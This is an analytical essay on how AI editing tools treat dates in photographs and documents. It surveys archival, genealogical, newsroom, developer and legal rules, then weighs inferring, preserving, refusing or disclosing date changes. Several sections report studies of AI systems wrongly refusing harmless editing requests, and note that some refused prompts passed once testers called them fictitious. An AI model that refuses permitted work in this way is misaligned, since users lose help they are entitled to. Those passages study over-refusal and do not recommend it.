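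The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva give the example of a test that comes out positive for 99% of true cases and 1% of false ones, which has a ratio of 99. A valid signature might have a ratio at least that high for the claim that nobody has altered the scan since it was signed. For the claim that the stamp shows the right day, the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay about the same, because a scan of a wrongly dated print gets a valid signature as easily as a scan of a correctly dated one.

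The party would need other evidence for the date, such as a relative who remembers the outing, the neighbouring prints or the council's records on the shop. The paper print would help too, since no model has edited it and an expert can examine its paper and dyes.

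## What existing rules ask of editing tools

Archives, family-history groups, newsrooms, AI developers and legislatures have written rules that apply to altered pictures and documents. A rule could require a tool or its user to infer the material's date, preserve the cues that indicate it, refuse some edits, or disclose what changed. Most existing rules call only for disclosure, usually of the use of AI rather than of how the edit affected the date cues.

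### Archives and libraries

*Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a white paper from a group led by the Library of Congress, sets out the position of many American archivists. It neither recommends nor opposes AI. It asks libraries, archives and museums to document an item when it is created, record any alterations an AI tool makes to it, and vouch for its authenticity when a reader gets access. Like InterPARES, it treats an item's authenticity as separate from the truth of its content. An archive that followed this advice would record that a model had changed the stamp on the 1982 snapshot, but it wouldn't have to find out whether the original stamp was right.

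FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft from a US federal group that writes digitisation guidelines, sorts the work of AI tools into three categories, illustrated here with edits to the snapshot.

| Category | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Helps a person without intentionally changing meaningful content | Correcting the colour balance |
| AI-modified | Materially alters content, but the source remains the basis of the result | Removing the date stamp; rebuilding the poster |
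| AI-generated | Produces all or much of the content from a prompt or other input | A new picture of a shopping street in 1982 |

The word "intentionally" makes some edits hard to classify. Noise reduction is one of FADGI's examples of assistance. If a generative model changes a digit on a number plate while reducing noise, nobody intended the change, so the edit could count as assisted. But the change also materially alters the content, so the edit could count as modified. An archivist who classified edits by what the user asked for would miss the changed digit, while classifying them by outcome would require comparing the two pictures closely.

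FADGI describes four levels of practice, from planning what to record to testing that the records are sound. At the third level, an institution records the AI system and its version, the action and its purpose, the source, the human involvement and the resulting change. At the fourth, it distinguishes verified information from attributed statements and from claims that nobody can check. This distinction would suit the snapshot well, because the archive could verify the scan date and attribute "14 September 1982" to the family.

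The only date field the draft names is "CreateDate", in an example of tampering where altering the entry in a signed record breaks the record's hash. This protects a date that someone has typed into the file, but not the stamp or the cars in the picture. FADGI also asks institutions to decide which copy of the metadata prevails when copies disagree, which is sensible when a file is dated 2026 and the catalogue says 1982. The draft is voluntary guidance for institutions and requires nothing of the companies that make editing tools.

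Archives can also control edits through contracts. The Trust in Archives Initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) announced documents for audiovisual archives, including questions to ask before accepting material, standard terms for describing AI-altered media, and licensing templates. Bedoya Huerta (2026), in *Trust in Archives Initiative*, describes two licence addenda, one that prohibits AI use and one that allows limited use with disclosure, review and approval. A film company that licensed a street photograph under the second addendum and wanted to change the photograph's year to 1992 would presumably have to ask the archive first. The archive could check the claim that the picture was a film prop, since it would know who the licensee was.

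### Family history

Family historians have gone further than archivists in one respect, because their main statement on images refers directly to time. The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026) include a position statement from 5 November 2025 on historical photographs, images of records and pictures of dead people. It has three rules:

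- Put a visible label on any image that AI has modified or generated.
- Cite the original source and state that the image was modified or generated, preferably with a list of the specific edits.
- Treat the image as an illustration, and do not use it "to prove identity, time, or place."

The third rule would prevent anyone from misdating the Thompson portrait because of its redrawn neckline and missing brooch. The family may make and share the altered version, provided that anyone who wants to date the portrait goes back to the original. Similarly, if sharpening brings out a faint number plate, a researcher would have to find the same letters in the unedited scan before relying on them. The rule is weakest when the original is lost, because the altered picture may then be the only evidence left.

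Several professional bodies, including the Association of Professional Genealogists and the National Genealogical Society, endorse the coalition's general principles, but their endorsement does not cover the statement on images. The general principles are milder. They call for disclosure "as context requires" when AI materially influences the content, while the statement on images calls for a label every time.

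FamilySearch, a large free genealogy site, has no policy restricting AI-altered photographs, although it is sometimes described as having one. Its *Upload Guidelines and Policies* (2017) do not mention AI, but they forbid editing photographs, documents and recordings in ways that make them "inaccurate, false, or misleading." The confusion may come from the site's user forum. In JonoT's thread *Please ban AI generated images*, a moderator wrote in June 2026 that AI-modified images could not be uploaded as photographs, but presented this as a personal opinion. Another member replied that the written rules contained no such restriction. In August, a reply on FamilySearch's behalf in lindsayanngermer1's thread *Thoughts on AI* confirmed that the site had no policy restricting AI images and called mentioning AI use in the description a "best practice".

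The 2017 rule might already cover the worst cases. One member in the August discussion showed a portrait in which an AI tool had given a man of at least 80 smooth skin and "a perfect 1960 haircut". Anyone who dated the picture by his hair or apparent age could be wrong by decades. The member argued that FamilySearch only needed to enforce its existing rule.

A forum administrator, giving a personal view, proposed regulating kinds of change instead of particular tools. Users could remove things added to a document before or during scanning, such as dust, creases and water stains, but could not make imaginative changes, including adding colour. This is a better test than whether the software uses AI, because many users don't know whether it does. Taken literally, though, it would let someone erase the pencilled 17 from the back of the snapshot or the "received" stamp from the tenant's letter,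 because people added both after the items were made.

Other sites have different rules. Find a Grave, which hosts memorial pages, bans "AI-generated or digitally created images" but doesn't make clear whether that includes lightly restored photographs. It asks contributors to include the GPS location of grave photographs where possible, but its general photo guidelines do not ask for the date. Ancestry's *Community Guidelines* forbid users from sharing content they know is false or misleading. If a model changed 1982 to 1983 in a picture and the owner uploaded it without noticing, the upload would break FamilySearch's rule but not Ancestry's.

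### Newsrooms and documentary makers

News agencies come closest to requiring that date cues be preserved, although their rules cover the whole scene. The Associated Press (AP) forbids its staff to digitally add anything to a photograph or remove anything from it. They may crop, convert to greyscale, modestly adjust tone and colour, and retouch scratches on scanned prints or marks left by dust on a camera sensor. AP guidance issued in 2023 applies the same rule to generative AI. Reuters also bars additions and deletions, along with excessive lightening, darkening, blurring or colour changes.

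Under the AP's rule, a picture editor could not erase the date stamp, the cars or the scaffolding, or let a model guess at the poster. Nobody would have to identify which details were cues, because the rule protects them all. But an editor may still be able to crop out the stamp. The ChatGPT-sharpened photograph of the party in Michigan would probably have broken the rule because of its invented details.

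News agencies give a picture's date in its caption. AP captions state when the photographer took the picture, and AP marks older pictures as file photographs. This addresses the most common deception, presenting an old picture as new, which restrictions on editing do not prevent. It works because the agency usually knows the photographer, whereas an editing service seldom knows who took the picture.

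These rules suit an organisation that sells accuracy and can dismiss people who break them, but not a consumer product.

Broadcasters' archives put more weight on labels. FIAT/IFTA's *Generative AI and AV Archives*, from the international federation of television archives, calls for clear labelling of all AI-generated elements, including text and transcriptions, above all in news. It acknowledges that smaller archives may struggle to keep up. PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries* explains that the alliance wrote its guidelines after members saw film-makers using generative AI to create synthetic primary sources, such as photorealistic images. If a documentary includes a convincing AI-generated street scene from "1982", a later film-maker might mistake it for archive material.

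### AI developers

Developers publish two kinds of rules. Usage policies bind the customer, while behaviour documents describe how the company wants its models to respond.

Under the usage policies, whether deception is prohibited depends mostly on its purpose. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids fraud, scams and impersonation. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also bars users from claiming that generated content is solely human work in order to deceive. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Anthropic's policy prohibits creating falsified documents, such as fake identity papers, licences and currency. None of these policies specifically mentions false dates, but all of them would prohibit changing the year to 1992 to support a false alibi and allow the same change for a film.

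OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can exercise judgement when instructions are incomplete. "Clean up this photo", for example, doesn't specify what to change. The new text has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

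Some of these values could apply to date cues. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about. On a natural reading, a model that had reconstructed the poster should tell the user that the lettering was a guess. Care includes following relevant professional norms, which might lead a model to treat an archivist's scan more cautiously than a birthday card. But the honesty requirement covers what the model tells the user, and someone who later sees the picture on social media won't see that explanation.

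The Model Spec gives little support for refusing an edit to protect the historical record. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the reorganisation, argues that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." By that reasoning, a model should remove the stamp when the owner asks, even if a future historian would want it. The updated Spec keeps a chain of command in which developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, so a company that built a scanning app for archives could instruct the model to leave all stamps and handwriting alone.

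The reorganisation probably changes less than its new headings suggest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The film prop is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples do not teach a model what to do in such cases because their answers are overdetermined.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses such cases more directly. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. This approach would favour making the edit to the prop, because most people who want a different year on an old snapshot are unlikely to be forging evidence. A request to alter the date on a medical record or a signed contract would deserve more suspicion. The constitution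 also holds that someone who gives a false reason to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result. It separates Claude's own honesty from whether Claude should help with a task that involves deception, which it treats as a matter of weighing harms.

How models apply these documents to dates is unknown, because no published test appears to measure how often they refuse to backdate a document. Such a test would need to include honest requests as well as fraudulent ones, to show whether models also refuse legitimate changes. For example, people who sign a contract in December may properly agree that it takes effect from October, and a clerk may need to correct a mistyped year.

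In March 2025, after users showed that ChatGPT could produce realistic fake receipts, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI defended the ability on grounds of creative freedom and pointed to the metadata in its images. The company relied on disclosure and on acting against users who broke its policies, not on refusal. This hints at how one developer has decided what to allow, but it is more than a year and a half old and therefore weak evidence of how current models behave.

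### Labelling laws

The main new laws on AI content also require disclosure. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as taking effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to mark their output, so their deadline may be later.

Article 50 divides the duty between the company that provides an AI system and the person or organisation that uses it. The provider must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. This duty does not apply where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Removing dust from the snapshot would probably qualify for this exception. Changing the stamp from 1982 to 1992 alters its meaning, so the exception should not apply. For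 dates, a test based on meaning is better than one based on the size of the edit. However, the provider may find it hard to sort edits this way automatically and could mark everything instead.

The user's duty concerns deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A museum that published the altered snapshot as a genuine picture from 1992 would have to disclose the manipulation. The family would not have to, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. An evidently fictional work, such as a feature film, needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. A separate duty applies to AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest, but it would not cover a rewritten private letter.

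California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after an amendment postponed it from January. It covers companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users, and it applies to images, video and audio but not to text. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the output and offer users the option of a visible one. The hidden disclosure must include, as far as feasible, the provider's name, the system and its version, and the time and date the content was created or altered.

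So California law does require a date, but it is the date of the edit. The cleaned-up snapshot would have a record of 5 December 2026, and the company would have met its duty even if the model had erased "14 SEP 82". From January 2027, the amendment also bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows an established standard, where keeping it is technically feasible. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed the time and date of capture. That option would help future historians date new photographs, but not those in albums from the 1980s.

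Otsuka and colleagues point out that a system that complies with Article 50 may still violate China's mandatory labelling rules, which they date to September 2025. A product sold in both markets would need to satisfy both sets of rules, neither of which is designed to preserve the cues inside a picture.

### Forged and backdated documents

Older forgery laws protect dates more directly than the new AI laws do. In England and Wales, a document is false under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 if it purports to have been made or altered on a date when it was not.

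Suppose a tenant had to give notice by 18 September, forgot, and on the 25th asks a language model to write the letter with the date 14 September. Although the tenant is the author and everything else in the letter may be true, the date alone makes the document false under the Act. To be guilty of forgery, the tenant must also intend someone to accept the letter as genuine and, because of that, to act against their own or another person's interests. Intending the landlord to give up a month's rent in this way would meet that condition.

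The Act covers formal and informal documents, as well as discs, tapes and other devices that store information. A family snapshot is less clearly a document in this sense than the letter is, and whether it counts would probably depend on how someone used it.

Section 134 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to prepare a "false or ante-dated" record, paper or other thing, intending to present it as genuine, for a fraudulent or deceitful purpose, in a trial or other legal proceeding. The wording is broad enough to include a photograph. The section applies only to material intended for such proceedings, so it does not make a false year in a family album a crime.

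Both laws distinguish a forgery from a film prop by the person's intent. A court can examine messages, motives and what happened to the file afterwards, but an editing model can't, so a refusal rule based on the legal test would make many mistakes. Neither offence covers accidents, such as a model changing the year while sharpening a scan, because nobody has the required intent.

### Where the rules agree and conflict

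None of these rules requires an editing tool to infer when the material it edits was made. They differ on the other three questions and on who is responsible.

| Rule | Preserve date cues? | Forbid some edits? | Disclose? | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADGI's draft | Only recorded dates | No | Yes, what the AI did | The institution |
| Trust in Archives licences | Not specifically | One version bans AI use | The other version requires it | The licensee |
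| Genealogy coalition | No, but bars altered images as proof of time | No | Yes, label and citation | Anyone who uses or shares the image |
| FamilySearch | Not specifically | Misleading edits | Encouraged | The uploader |
| AP | Yes, in effect | Adding or removing elements | Date in the caption | Staff |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Not specifically | Harmful requests | Honesty towards the user | OpenAI, through training |
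| EU Article 50 | No | No | Yes, use of AI | The provider and professional users |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | No | Yes, including the date of the edit | The provider |
| Forgery laws | No | False dates meant to deceive | No | The person who makes the document |

The rules disagree most sharply on whether a label makes an altered image acceptable. The genealogy coalition would accept a colourised print with a label and a citation, but the AP would not distribute a picture with invented details as news, however it was labelled. Both positions make sense for their own purposes, but a consumer editing tool serves both groups.

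Disclosure can also conflict with privacy. Murray and Sternfeld warn that detailed provenance data, including timestamps and coordinates, can endanger people once it leaves the institution that holds it. A witness who filmed soldiers from a bedroom window may have good reason to remove the exact time. A product that made every date permanent would help historians but put that witness at risk. FADGI accordingly lets institutions restrict access to such information.

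The largest gap in the rules is accidental changes to dates. Suppose someone types "clean up this photo", the model changes an 82 to an 83, and the owner doesn't notice. Forgery law doesn't apply, and the label that the EU or California requires would show only that AI had edited the file. FamilySearch's rule against misleading edits makes the uploader responsible, but the uploader doesn't know anything is wrong. The company that runs the editing tool is best placed to catch the error because it has both versions of the picture, but no rule in the table specifically requires it to compare their dates.

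## What each behaviour would achieve and cost

No rule makes an editing product check for accidental changes to dates, so anyone who thinks it should do so needs an argument. A simple one has three premises:

1. People rely on dates when they judge whether a photograph or document is good evidence.
2. Generative editing can change date cues without the user's knowledge.
3. The editing product can often detect such a change or avoid making it.

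If these premises are true, and the drawbacks of protection are smaller than the harm it prevents, products should protect date cues. This argument covers only changes that users don't know about. Someone who asks for 1992 knows the year will change, so the case for refusing that request needs a fourth premise, that the product can identify users who mean to deceive.

The first premise is true of courts, landlords and newsrooms. Most edited pictures never reach them, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Easier forgery weakens the case for protecting some signs of a picture's date more than others. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that many institutions rely on proofs that were informative because they were hard to fabricate, and that generative models have made them easy to fabricate. A date stamp is therefore weaker evidence than it was. A poster, a number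 plate and a shadow that agree with each other lose less of their value as evidence, because a forger has to get all of them right.

There is good evidence for the second premise, at least for pictures. Poynter (2026) describes how a Utah sheriff's office promoted a "much clearer image" of the suspect in the killing of Charlie Kirk, then admitted that AI seemed to have altered it and might have distorted details such as the decals on a shirt. Viewers are poor at noticing such changes. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 59 people as they viewed photographs, some with an object replaced by AI. The trial counts imply that they looked at the altered area about 81% of the time but recognised the picture as edited only about half the time. They did worse when the new object suited the scene, as a changed digit would. Their task was easier in two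 ways than noticing a changed date stamp, since they knew that some pictures were edited, and even the smallest edits covered about 5% of the frame, far more than a date stamp does. However, the owner of a snapshot can compare it with the original. How often edits change a date is still unknown.

The third premise holds for stated dates, because software can compare the text before and after an edit. It holds much less well for implied cues. The argument is therefore stronger for checking text and keeping the original than for a duty to protect every cue.

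### Inferring the date

A model that infers dates would help someone sort a box of undated prints. It could also help a designer who wants a convincing 1992 street by identifying which cars came later.

Models still misdate many pictures, but the risk to privacy is a more serious objection, and it applies even when the dates are right. *VeilLens* (2026), a study of privacy in shared photographs, points out that anyone can now upload another person's photo and get detailed inferences that used to require expertise. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) reviews evidence that several pictures together reveal much more about someone than one does. Dates add to the risk because they show whether the other information is current. Suppose a woman who has left a violent partner posts a picture of a street market. The stalls may reveal the town to him, and a poster on the wall could reveal whether she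 was there last week or three years ago, which he also needs to know to find her.

A single editing product can't do much about this by declining to infer dates, since the man could use another model, but it can avoid making things worse. Using an estimated date to check an edit and then discarding it reveals nothing new, while writing estimates into every file would expose people who never asked for them. The product should therefore add estimated dates to a file only when the user requests it.

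The same kind of analysis can also protect people's privacy. *VeilLens* shows users which clues in a picture give information away and how much of the picture they would lose by removing each one. In a test on 1,454 images, its edits roughly halved an average privacy-risk score. A product that can find date cues could list them for a historian to keep or for the woman at the market to blur.

### Preserving the cues

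Preservation doesn't require the model to guess anyone's motives, and the mistakes it leads to are easier to fix. If a model leaves the date stamp in place after "clean up this photo" and the owner wanted it gone, a second request removes it in seconds. If the model removes the stamp and the owner saves the result over the only copy, the date may be lost for good.

The main difficulty is that people own their photographs and often want them to look different. In the Australian study of people editing their own pictures, Wu and colleagues found that participants were very reluctant to alter faces, accepted limited changes to bodies and clothes, and considered the surroundings "safe" to change. But the surroundings hold most of the implied date cues. Participants also tended to edit older photographs slightly more, although a sample of 12 people is only weak evidence of this. A product that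 protected every cue would therefore obstruct the edits people feel freest to make, perhaps on the photographs they most want to change.

That is a good reason to make preservation a default that the owner can override, rather than a rule. If the owner asks the model to remove the stamp or make a cloudy day sunny, the model should do it. Other people have some interest in the picture, including the relatives who appear in it and descendants who may one day want to date it. Keeping the unedited file serves them well enough without letting them veto the owner's edits.

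Someone might reply that ordinary software has never had to protect dates. Nobody expects a crop tool to block a user from cutting off the corner with the date stamp. The comparison is fair, and it counts against refusing requested changes. It also supports preserving everything else, because a crop that removes the stamp doesn't redraw the poster as well. If generative models were held to the same standard, they would change only what the user asked them to change.

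Keeping the original also creates a risk, because a witness who removes the time from a video doesn't want an unedited copy on a company's server. The safest arrangement is probably to store the original on the user's device, with an obvious way to delete it.

### Refusing the edit

Refusal stops a forgery before anyone has to spot it, which matters because recipients may not be good at spotting forgeries. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) describes a test set in which editing models changed years, dates and amounts in photographed documents while the layout and paper texture stayed the same. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced loan professionals 134 forged financial documents without telling them that anything was wrong. Only 14 of the 132 judgements they returned (10.6%) cited real evidence of the forgery.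 All 14 relied on mismatched names or other identifiers, and none on how the page looked. The study had only three reviewers and its forgeries did not alter dates, but a false date that agreed with the rest of the file would presumably be at least as hard to notice.

Against this stands the problem of false alarms, which is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that people make 1,000,000 edits and intend 1,000 of them to deceive someone about a date. A detector catches 90% of the deceptive edits and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 900 deceptive requests and 49,950 harmless ones. If $p$ is the share of edits that are deceptive, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

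$$\pi = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

Fewer than one in fifty flags is correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to about 47%, so even with a detector this good, slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong.

A product could do better by checking only the requests that ask for a different date. Say there are 10,000 of these, including all 1,000 deceptive ones.

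| What the detector checks | False-alarm rate | Deceptive edits flagged | Harmless edits flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 edits | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| All 1,000,000 edits | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| The 10,000 requests to change a date | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| The same 10,000, when honest and deceptive requests look alike | 90% | 900 | 8,100 | 10% |

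The 67% is too high. Honest and deceptive people who want to change the year on a snapshot may upload the same kind of picture and type the same words. A detector that can't tell them apart can catch 90% of the deceptive requests only by flagging 90% of the honest ones too. One flag in ten would then be right, the same as if it flagged requests at random.

Whether refusal is worthwhile also depends on what each kind of outcome is worth. Let $B$ be the harm that stopping one deception prevents, $c$ the cost of refusing one honest person, and $d$ the share of deceivers who simply go and use another tool. Refusal does more good than harm if

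$$\pi\,(1-d)\,B > (1-\pi)\,c$$

Running the 5% detector on all edits does more good than harm only if stopping one deception is worth more than about 55 wrongful refusals, or more than 111 if half of the deceivers switch tools.

Developers sometimes accept a ratio like that. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. The company expected many false alarms but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A false year on a photograph can do serious harm, such as making someone lose a court case, but the harm is much smaller than that of an epidemic.

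Rates of wrongful refusal vary widely. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 5,940 editing requests to each of four systems, including one from Google and one from OpenAI. The requests included harmless ones, some to crop a picture or improve its quality and others to blur sensitive or identifying details. The Google system blocked 14.0% of these harmless requests and the OpenAI system 11.5%. On 200 ordinary photographs, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%.

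That contrast slightly exaggerates the effect of a picture's subject, because the higher figures include requests to blur details in violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe pictures. For safe pictures on sensitive themes, the figures calculated from the paper's numbers are about 11% and 7%. Each model is also older or cheaper than its maker's best. But even a rate of 0.7% would mean about 7,000 wrongful refusals in a million edits.

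Image generators show a similar spread. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of 5,493 requests, while GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. The prompts were neutrally worded but came from a collection of social stereotypes, so they are harder than typical requests. Language models' refusal rates depend heavily on the field and framing of the prompt. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of runs on 12 benign biology prompts. Across all the study's prompts, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% in their standard form and 86.7% under one alternative framing.

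Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's filter against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons requests refused just 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use. In the example above, that rate would make about 64% of flags correct. The filter first runs a check that takes very little compute on everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, so a first-stage mistake doesn't become a refusal. This design would work well for finding accidental changes, because a second model can compare the two pictures more carefully. It would do little to identify people who intend to deceive, because neither picture shows what someone plans to do with the photograph.

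Filters that respond to wording do the most harm to fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital and that Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless prompts as dangerous "cyber content". Some refused prompts worked when retried, and others worked only after the testers stated that the content was fictitious. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that the OpenAI system refused one harmful prompt on every run but allowed another, which a moderation tool had scored as equally risky, on a third of its runs. They suspect that particular words triggered the refusals. A date filter built this way might block an honest clerk's request because it contains the word "backdate" and allow a fraudster's request to "fix the typo".

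Refusal can even endanger people. The Google and OpenAI systems blocked about a fifth of requests to make violent or otherwise unsafe pictures safer or to hide sensitive details in them. A journalist who needs to hide a clock or a face in footage of a shooting would be making this kind of request, and a rule against removing date cues would give the systems another reason to refuse it.

Refusals may also push people to other tools. One of the four systems, an Alibaba model that the team ran on its own hardware, refused none of the 5,940 requests, including those with harmful intent. Each edit cost about 1.4 cents at the rental price the team assumed for two powerful graphics processors. Anyone with a little skill can change an 8 to a 9 in older software too.

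Defenders of refusal can argue that many people who try to deceive won't put much effort into it. A tenant who remembers the deadline at midnight may give up after one refusal rather than set up a model on rented hardware. This seems plausible for casual deception, but nobody appears to have measured how many people give up. The argument hardly applies to organised fraud, where one person can set up an unrestricted tool for everyone else.

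### Telling people what changed

Disclosure directly addresses accidental changes. A model can show a notice such as "The last digit of the date stamp changed from 2 to 3. Restore it?" without guessing what the user intended. If the alarm is false, the user only has to glance at the notice, whereas a refusal would have blocked the edit. If the notice is also saved in the file, it can help someone who finds the picture decades later.

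The weakness of a check that covers only text is that users could easily take the absence of a notice as a guarantee that the date cues are intact, when it is only mild evidence. Suppose that 10,000 of a million edits accidentally damage a date cue, half of them in text and half in objects and shadows. If the check catches 90% of the damage in text, it would find 4,500 of these edits and miss 5,500. An edit without a notice would then still have a 0.55% chance of damage, compared with 1% before the check.

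Studies of public labels suggest that people do make this sort of mistake. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated images made participants more likely to believe misleading claims shown with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled ones. An earlier experiment with headlines found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the medium. If it holds for photographs, labelling every AI-edited picture could make the most common deception, a genuine old picture with a false caption, more believable.

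More careful wording might not be enough. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which unlabelled items gained credibility even after participants had heard how the labelling worked. But those participants were judging many items from strangers, whereas the owner of a snapshot is looking at one familiar picture and would probably make better use of a notice like "Text checked; objects and shadows not checked". Deng adds that a blanket "Made with AI" label doesn't distinguish a photographer who removed a stray object from someone who fabricated the whole scene, and that people soon stop noticing such warnings. A product should therefore show notices only for changes that matter and name the change each time.

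Signed records can also give people too much confidence. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that promoters of Content Credentials have sometimes overstated what the technology does, although its designers never meant it to establish authenticity. Sources also disagree about what a missing record should mean. Poynter expects that once such records are normal, their absence will warn audiences to be sceptical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a record as evidence when present and "silent when absent". The second view is fairer to old family albums, because their photos were taken before signed records existed.

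Disclosure also has to allow some information to stay secret. Avid (2025), which makes software for newsrooms, proposes a short note for each removal, such as "GPS removed to protect a source". It also warns that thumbnails and earlier linked versions can reveal what the editor took out. Documentary makers have accepted much larger alterations on similar terms. KQED reports that the film *Welcome to Chechnya* placed volunteers' faces over those of people facing persecution, and that the Archival Producers Alliance regards this as a good use of AI.

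Avid's sample note may reveal too much, because a hostile reader would learn from it that there is a source to look for. "Some data withheld by the publisher" would be safer. C2PA's guidance allows a publisher to keep a detailed record internally and distribute a less detailed version, so the newsroom can still prove the date to a court if it has to.

### The price of checks and records

The computing costs are small. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one edit through the three paid services cost between 1.1 and 3.9 cents and took between 6 and 18 seconds. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports the cost of a safety guard that makes up to four model calls per query. A guarded query with an image cost $0.00086 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old and cheap model. Checking a million edits at that price would cost $860, while the edits would cost $39,000 on Google's system. This gives only the order of magnitude,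 because a check for date changes would be a different task, perhaps with larger pictures. Costs can fall quickly. Anthropic's first filter added 23.7% to the cost of running its models, and the newer one adds about 1%.

Delay is a bigger constraint than money. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a guard that gives its verdict in a single step with one that first writes out its reasoning. The single-step guard was about 150 times faster and slightly better at judging whether a model's response was harmful. If the single-step guard took a tenth of a second, the reasoning guard would take 15 seconds, roughly as long as the edit. Both guards had more trouble with images than with text, and an older guard designed for images scored less than 1 out of 100 on a set of harmful pictures. Since date cues are mostly visual, a fast check might miss many of them.

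Companies can hide the delay by running a slow check in the background. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI sometimes does this with a safety model that reasons before it decides. If the check finishes after the user has downloaded the edit, the company can no longer refuse it, but can still send a message that the stamp has changed.

Signing a provenance record takes almost no time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) measured about 0.04 milliseconds for a digital signature on a small credential. Hashing a large photograph takes longer, but the time is still negligible compared with an edit that takes several seconds.

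The engineering around the signature is the expensive part. DigiCert (2026) argues that the free software for Content Credentials is only a starting point, because a working service also needs certificates and people to run it. DigiCert sells certificates, so it has a reason to stress this, but the point is sound. Engineers also have to do the dull work of testing that the record survives every step between the edit and the download, and test again whenever a step changes. Nobody appears to have published what this costs. C2PA also allows a company to keep files small by storing the record at an external address, but the record then lasts only as long as someone maintains the server, which makes this a poor choice for an album.

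Judging by these figures, any company that already sells millions of edits can probably afford to compare text and keep originals. A small developer might reasonably do without signed records, but it could still save each edit as a new file and copy the original's metadata into it.

### Six requests and their uses

The table applies this to the three variants of the street snapshot and to three other requests. The middle column gives the response that would suit most people who send the request, and the right-hand column gives a use where that response would be wrong.

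| Request | Response that suits most users | Use that would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the date stamp from the snapshot | Remove it, keep the other cues and offer to save the date in the file | The owner wants to hide the date from a court |
| Change its year to 1992 | Make the change and record it in the file | Supporting a false alibi |
| Change its year to 1992 for a film prop | The same | The same, if the explanation is a lie |
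| Change the date on a signed contract | Decline, and offer a dated amendment | A prop contract for the same film |
| Sharpen a news photograph | Preserve every cue, leave illegible text blurred and list the changes | The picture would expose a witness |
| Move a chapter of a novel from 1982 to 1992 | Rewrite it freely and point out details that no longer fit | The "chapter" is a real letter |

The second and third requests get the same response because a liar could easily add the words "film prop". Treating them differently would mainly penalise honest people who didn't think to explain themselves. The response would change if the conversation mentioned something more specific, such as an insurance claim or a police interview, because the model would then have evidence of a particular use rather than just the possibility of one.

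The case for refusal is strongest for the contract. Its signatures and stamps show that it is finished, so the request is visibly different from one to redate a draft. The loan study suggests that the recipient may well miss a false date. Refusal also takes little away from honest users. Two companies that want an earlier start date, for example, can state it in an amendment that carries its true date. In terms of the inequality, $B$ is large, $c$ is small, and $\pi$ is probably higher than for snapshots. The film company with a prop contract loses something, but it could start from a blank template instead of a signed original.

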